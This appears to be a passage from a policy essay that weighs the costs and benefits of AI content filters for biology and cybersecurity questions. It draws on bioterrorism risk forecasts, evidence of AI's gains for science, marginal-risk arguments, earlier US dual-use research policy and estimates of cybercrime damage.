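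The package reduces the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, this would save 850 lives a year on average, worth about $7.4 billion. The benefit would be greater for larger epidemics. But the scenario assumes AI far more capable than what existed when the experts answered. In the Active Site trial, only about 5% of beginners with AI completed the core tasks, which are easier than making a flu virus.

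The experts considered a good score on a written test slightly more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to do the laboratory work, which is odd and suggests that the forecasts are rough. The institute also found that o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. On a literal reading, the experts' forecast should then have risen to 1.5%.

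A later survey by the same institute does not show such a rise. Parry and colleagues asked a different group to estimate the chance of an outbreak that causes 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the group learned the results of the laboratory trial. The middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasts included laboratory accidents, so they do not estimate the risk from terrorism alone.

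Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what would change their estimates. If a future trial found that AI raised beginners' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. The forecast risk would roughly double while the success rate rose fivefold, presumably because most people who gain the skill don't want to kill anyone.

GovAI's paper on bioterrorism estimates only the risk from lone attackers and very small groups. It multiplies the number of people with the necessary ability by the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the likely deaths. In its main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion of damage. The 90% range for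 the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model estimated a smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

To set a filter, a company needs to know the chance that a single answer leads to an attack, which none of these forecasts gives. If AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack by giving 10,000 harmful answers worldwide, the average chance per answer is about 1 in 1.2 million, and the strict filter in the example is justified. If the same added risk comes from a million harmful answers, the chance is about 1 in 120 million, and only the looser filter is justified. Companies could narrow this range by sharing what they know about how many seriously harmful requests they receive.

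### What science has gained so far

OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio measured one benefit directly in 2025. They asked GPT-5 to improve a routine method for copying DNA, using harmless material. Scientists tested its suggestions and sent it the results, and after several rounds the method produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) cautions that the gain is specific to this set-up. Most of the gain came from one simple change to how the scientists handled the cells. Improving this one step would not speed up a whole research project by the same factor.

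In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million research papers from several eras of AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. They also became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But ambitious and well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the tools probably caused only part of the difference. The study also found that the range of topics shrank by 4.63% as scientists adopted AI, so more papers do not mean proportionally more knowledge.

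In industry, the gains are mostly in office work. R&D World reports that the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences association, surveyed 300 industry leaders in spring 2026. Of these, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, 21% in research analysis and only 1% in the laboratory. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth doubts that faster tools will speed up science much if the real delays lie elsewhere.

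If Requarth is right, blocking a question hinders science less than enthusiasts fear. The same reasoning applies to attackers, who also have to work in a laboratory. Someone who believes that practical work limits how much AI can help terrorists should therefore not assume that AI will transform medicine next year, and someone who expects rapid cures should take the danger more seriously.

A comparison that includes unlikely disasters but leaves out unlikely discoveries will favour restriction too much. Suppose one blocked question in a billion delays by a year a drug that would save 10,000 lives annually. At $8.75 million a life, this raises the average cost of a blocked question from $20 to $107.50. The strict filter's extra cost then rises from $1.7 million to about $9.1 million, and the filter is no longer worthwhile even if a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing catastrophe.

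### Precaution

People who favour precaution accept that the probabilities are uncertain and see this as a reason for care, because a company can loosen an overly strict filter a month later but nobody can undo an epidemic. They add that the people who would die in one have not agreed to the risk, and that many of them would never have used the assistant.

The RAND report that proposed nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks presents a moderate version of this view. Guerra, its lead author, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" but that several layers of protection are needed.

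The calculation can include precaution by giving catastrophes extra weight. If a society would pay ten times as much to avoid a single $1 trillion disaster as to avoid the same damage spread over many small accidents, the break-even chance in the example falls from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 30 million. Because the weight is explicit, governments and companies can debate it openly.

Restrictions can also contribute to irreversible harm, because a filter that slows vaccine research may lead to more deaths from natural epidemics. Precaution is therefore a much better reason to strictly limit the few questions that would help someone cause mass death than to block biology in general.

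### Marginal risk as the test

The second position holds that restricting a model is pointless unless the model adds to what people can already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement that governments and developers should judge open models by this marginal risk. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) called for a sound account of how AI would raise biological risk, and a robust way to test that account, before anyone concludes that it does.

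Supporters often skip the comparison that their own principle requires. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on release day is not enough for an open model, because users may later retrain it. Developers would have to repeat the comparison when the model or its use changes.

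The test also goes wrong when every company applies it separately. If ten companies' models all answer the same harmful question, each company can truthfully say that refusing would achieve almost nothing because the attacker would go to one of the other nine, even though the attacker might have nowhere to go if all ten refused. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes minimum standards for every developer. Marshall and colleagues add that an attacker can spread questions over several models to exploit the gaps in each.

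Marginal risk is the right way to measure harm, but the baseline should be what attackers could do if all the major developers took reasonable precautions. No agreement among developers can restrict models that people have already downloaded, so those models have to be part of the baseline.

### Open science with stronger defences

Supporters of open science would rather make attacks less damaging than restrict knowledge. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls on the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, medical treatments and tracing the source of an attack. It also calls for safeguards on models. A Belfer Center report from August 2026 recommends regularly checking how regulation affects innovation.

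Better defences change the comparison by reducing the damage an attack can do. If early detection and fast vaccines halved the damage in the example to $500 billion, the strict filter would be worthwhile only if the chance were above about 1 in 1.5 million. These defences would also help against natural epidemics, accidents and attackers who never use AI. RAND counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because attackers have less reason to attempt an attack that is unlikely to spread.

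Many specialised biological AI tools are already open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. It cites another in which 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A strict chatbot filter may still stop a beginner who needs an assistant to operate these tools, but it does not stop a specialist who can use them directly, which strengthens the case for defence.

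Defences take years to build, however, and a vaccine arrives after the first people have died. Once defences exist, they are a reason to loosen filters, but a government that has only promised them should not expect developers to act as if they already work.

### What older dual-use policy can teach

Governments had to weigh the benefits of research against the risk of misuse long before AI assistants existed. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two papers on bird flu leave out important details, but it reversed its advice in 2012 and the journals published them. In March 2012 the US government began requiring federal agencies to review certain dual-use research, weigh its risks against its benefits and reduce the risks where they could. The government paused funding for some especially risky virus research in 2014 and ended the pause in 2017 with a new review process, in which reviewers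 had to ask, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question.

That last question is useful for AI too. If a weaker model can explain a published paper just as well, sending the request there loses almost no scientific benefit. Refusing loses much more when only the strongest model can help design a new medicine, so vetting may be worth the effort.

Under the older policies, reviewers judged whole projects, so they knew about the laboratory, its staff and its safety arrangements. An AI company could review the projects of vetted biologists in the same way, but not 10 million anonymous questions. Federal research rules also depended largely on government funding, and an assistant's users may have no funder.

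The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, developed a broader framework in 2018. It covers how easy a technology is to use, how well it would work as a weapon, what resources an attacker would need, and what could reduce the harm. Their *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) applies this framework to specialised biological AI tools. It found that existing tools could design toxins, but these would probably pose a local threat. It also found that no tool at the time could design a new virus from scratch, and that AI did not necessarily remove the barriers to physical production.

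The academies recommended an "if-then" strategy, under which officials would decide in advance which developments should trigger a new risk assessment. One trigger would be an AI model that could predictably generate a new, functioning virus. Within months, in September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working viruses with AI-designed genomes. Those viruses infect only bacteria, but the result shows why officials should prepare for such developments rather than rely on a list of what AI cannot do.

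An if-then strategy avoids restricting research on the basis of predictions that may prove wrong. It works only if someone notices the trigger in time and has the authority to act. The academies also warned against confusing capability with intent, since a restriction based on capability alone mostly affects people who intend no harm.

### Whether such calculations give false precision

Critics can reasonably object that multiplying several guesses produces a number that looks more scientific than it is. GovAI acknowledges that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents. Terrorism risk specialists often recommend combining numbers with a written assessment, because attacks are too rare to give reliable frequencies. Anterola and colleagues declined to propose a numerical threshold for biology because they considered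 the evidence too limited.

This is a good reason not to publish a figure without its range, but a weaker reason not to calculate one at all. A company that chooses the strict filter in the example is acting as if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 3 million, even if nobody has done the calculation, and writing the number down lets other people challenge it.

The company only needs to know whether the chance is above or below the break-even point. If the plausible range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the strict filter is worthwhile throughout. If it runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion, the company cannot choose between the filters by calculation and has to judge how much caution is right. It can still look for measures that make sense across most of the range, such as fallback and better targeting.

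Guesses about misuse risk are less arbitrary when they start from history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using past frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much risk the models add. This method works better for crimes that happen every day than for attacks that have almost never happened.

Calculations of benefit and risk are most harmful when people use them to end an argument, because the result depends on assumptions that are easy to change. Someone who wants a strict filter can raise the assumed damage from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and someone who wants a loose one can assume that the damage is far less likely. A company should therefore settle its assumptions before it sees which filter they favour, and publish enough of them for outsiders to test alternatives.

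### Why cybercrime and mass-casualty weapons need different answers

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 earlier estimates and puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes fraud and spending on defence. Most of it comes from many small crimes, since even the 2017 WannaCry outbreak cost at most about $10 billion.

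An AI-driven increase of 20% would therefore add about $100 billion a year, the same as GovAI's main bioterrorism scenario. But the cybercrime losses would occur every year and be spread over a huge number of victims. In GovAI's scenario, a lone attacker would cause an epidemic in about one year out of 100, and it could kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

The filter example shows the same difference. Suppose 100,000 of 10 million security questions are harmful, and each harmful answer has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a $100,000 theft. A filter that catches 95% instead of 90% stops 5,000 more harmful answers and prevents about 50 thefts, worth $5 million. The strict biology filter also prevented $5 million of expected harm, but by removing a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing $1 trillion.

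A company can learn from 50 thefts by loosening the filter for a month, examining the cases that follow and tightening it again if the losses are too high. Insurers can compensate many of the victims, and police can arrest some of the thieves before they steal again. With the biology filter, a year without an attack is almost no evidence that the setting is right, and the first clear evidence that it is wrong could be a catastrophe. This difference justifies a larger safety margin for mass-casualty weapons than for theft, even when the expected damage is equal.

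Lukosiute and colleagues warn that cybercrime data are too poor to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI. A 2% rise would add $10 billion of damage a year, but it would be undetectable because the total is so uncertain. Companies can learn more from individual cases, criminal forums and the code in malicious software than from national statistics.

False positives also do a different kind of harm in security than in biology. A filter that stops a defender from repairing a flaw may enable the crime it was meant to prevent, and it uses up part of the head start that early access gives defenders. Blocking a virologist's question can also weaken society's defences, but usually over years rather than days. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's overall effect on cybercrime could be beneficial.

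Releasing the most capable hacking models to the public with a loose filter is still hard to justify. Anterola and colleagues calculated that to keep the added damage from a model like Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to limit exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring. That implies roughly $67 billion of added damage a year from public access, although they chose many of the inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration.

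Some cyberattacks also resemble biological weapons because they can spread out of control. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers programs that copy themselves between computers and destroy data. In a small survey, experts and forecasters imagined that AI had given a quarter of moderately skilled attackers the hardest ability needed to make one. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Developers should therefore treat help with such worms more like help with a biological weapon than help with fraud, and block it strictly even when this inconveniences some legitimate researchers.
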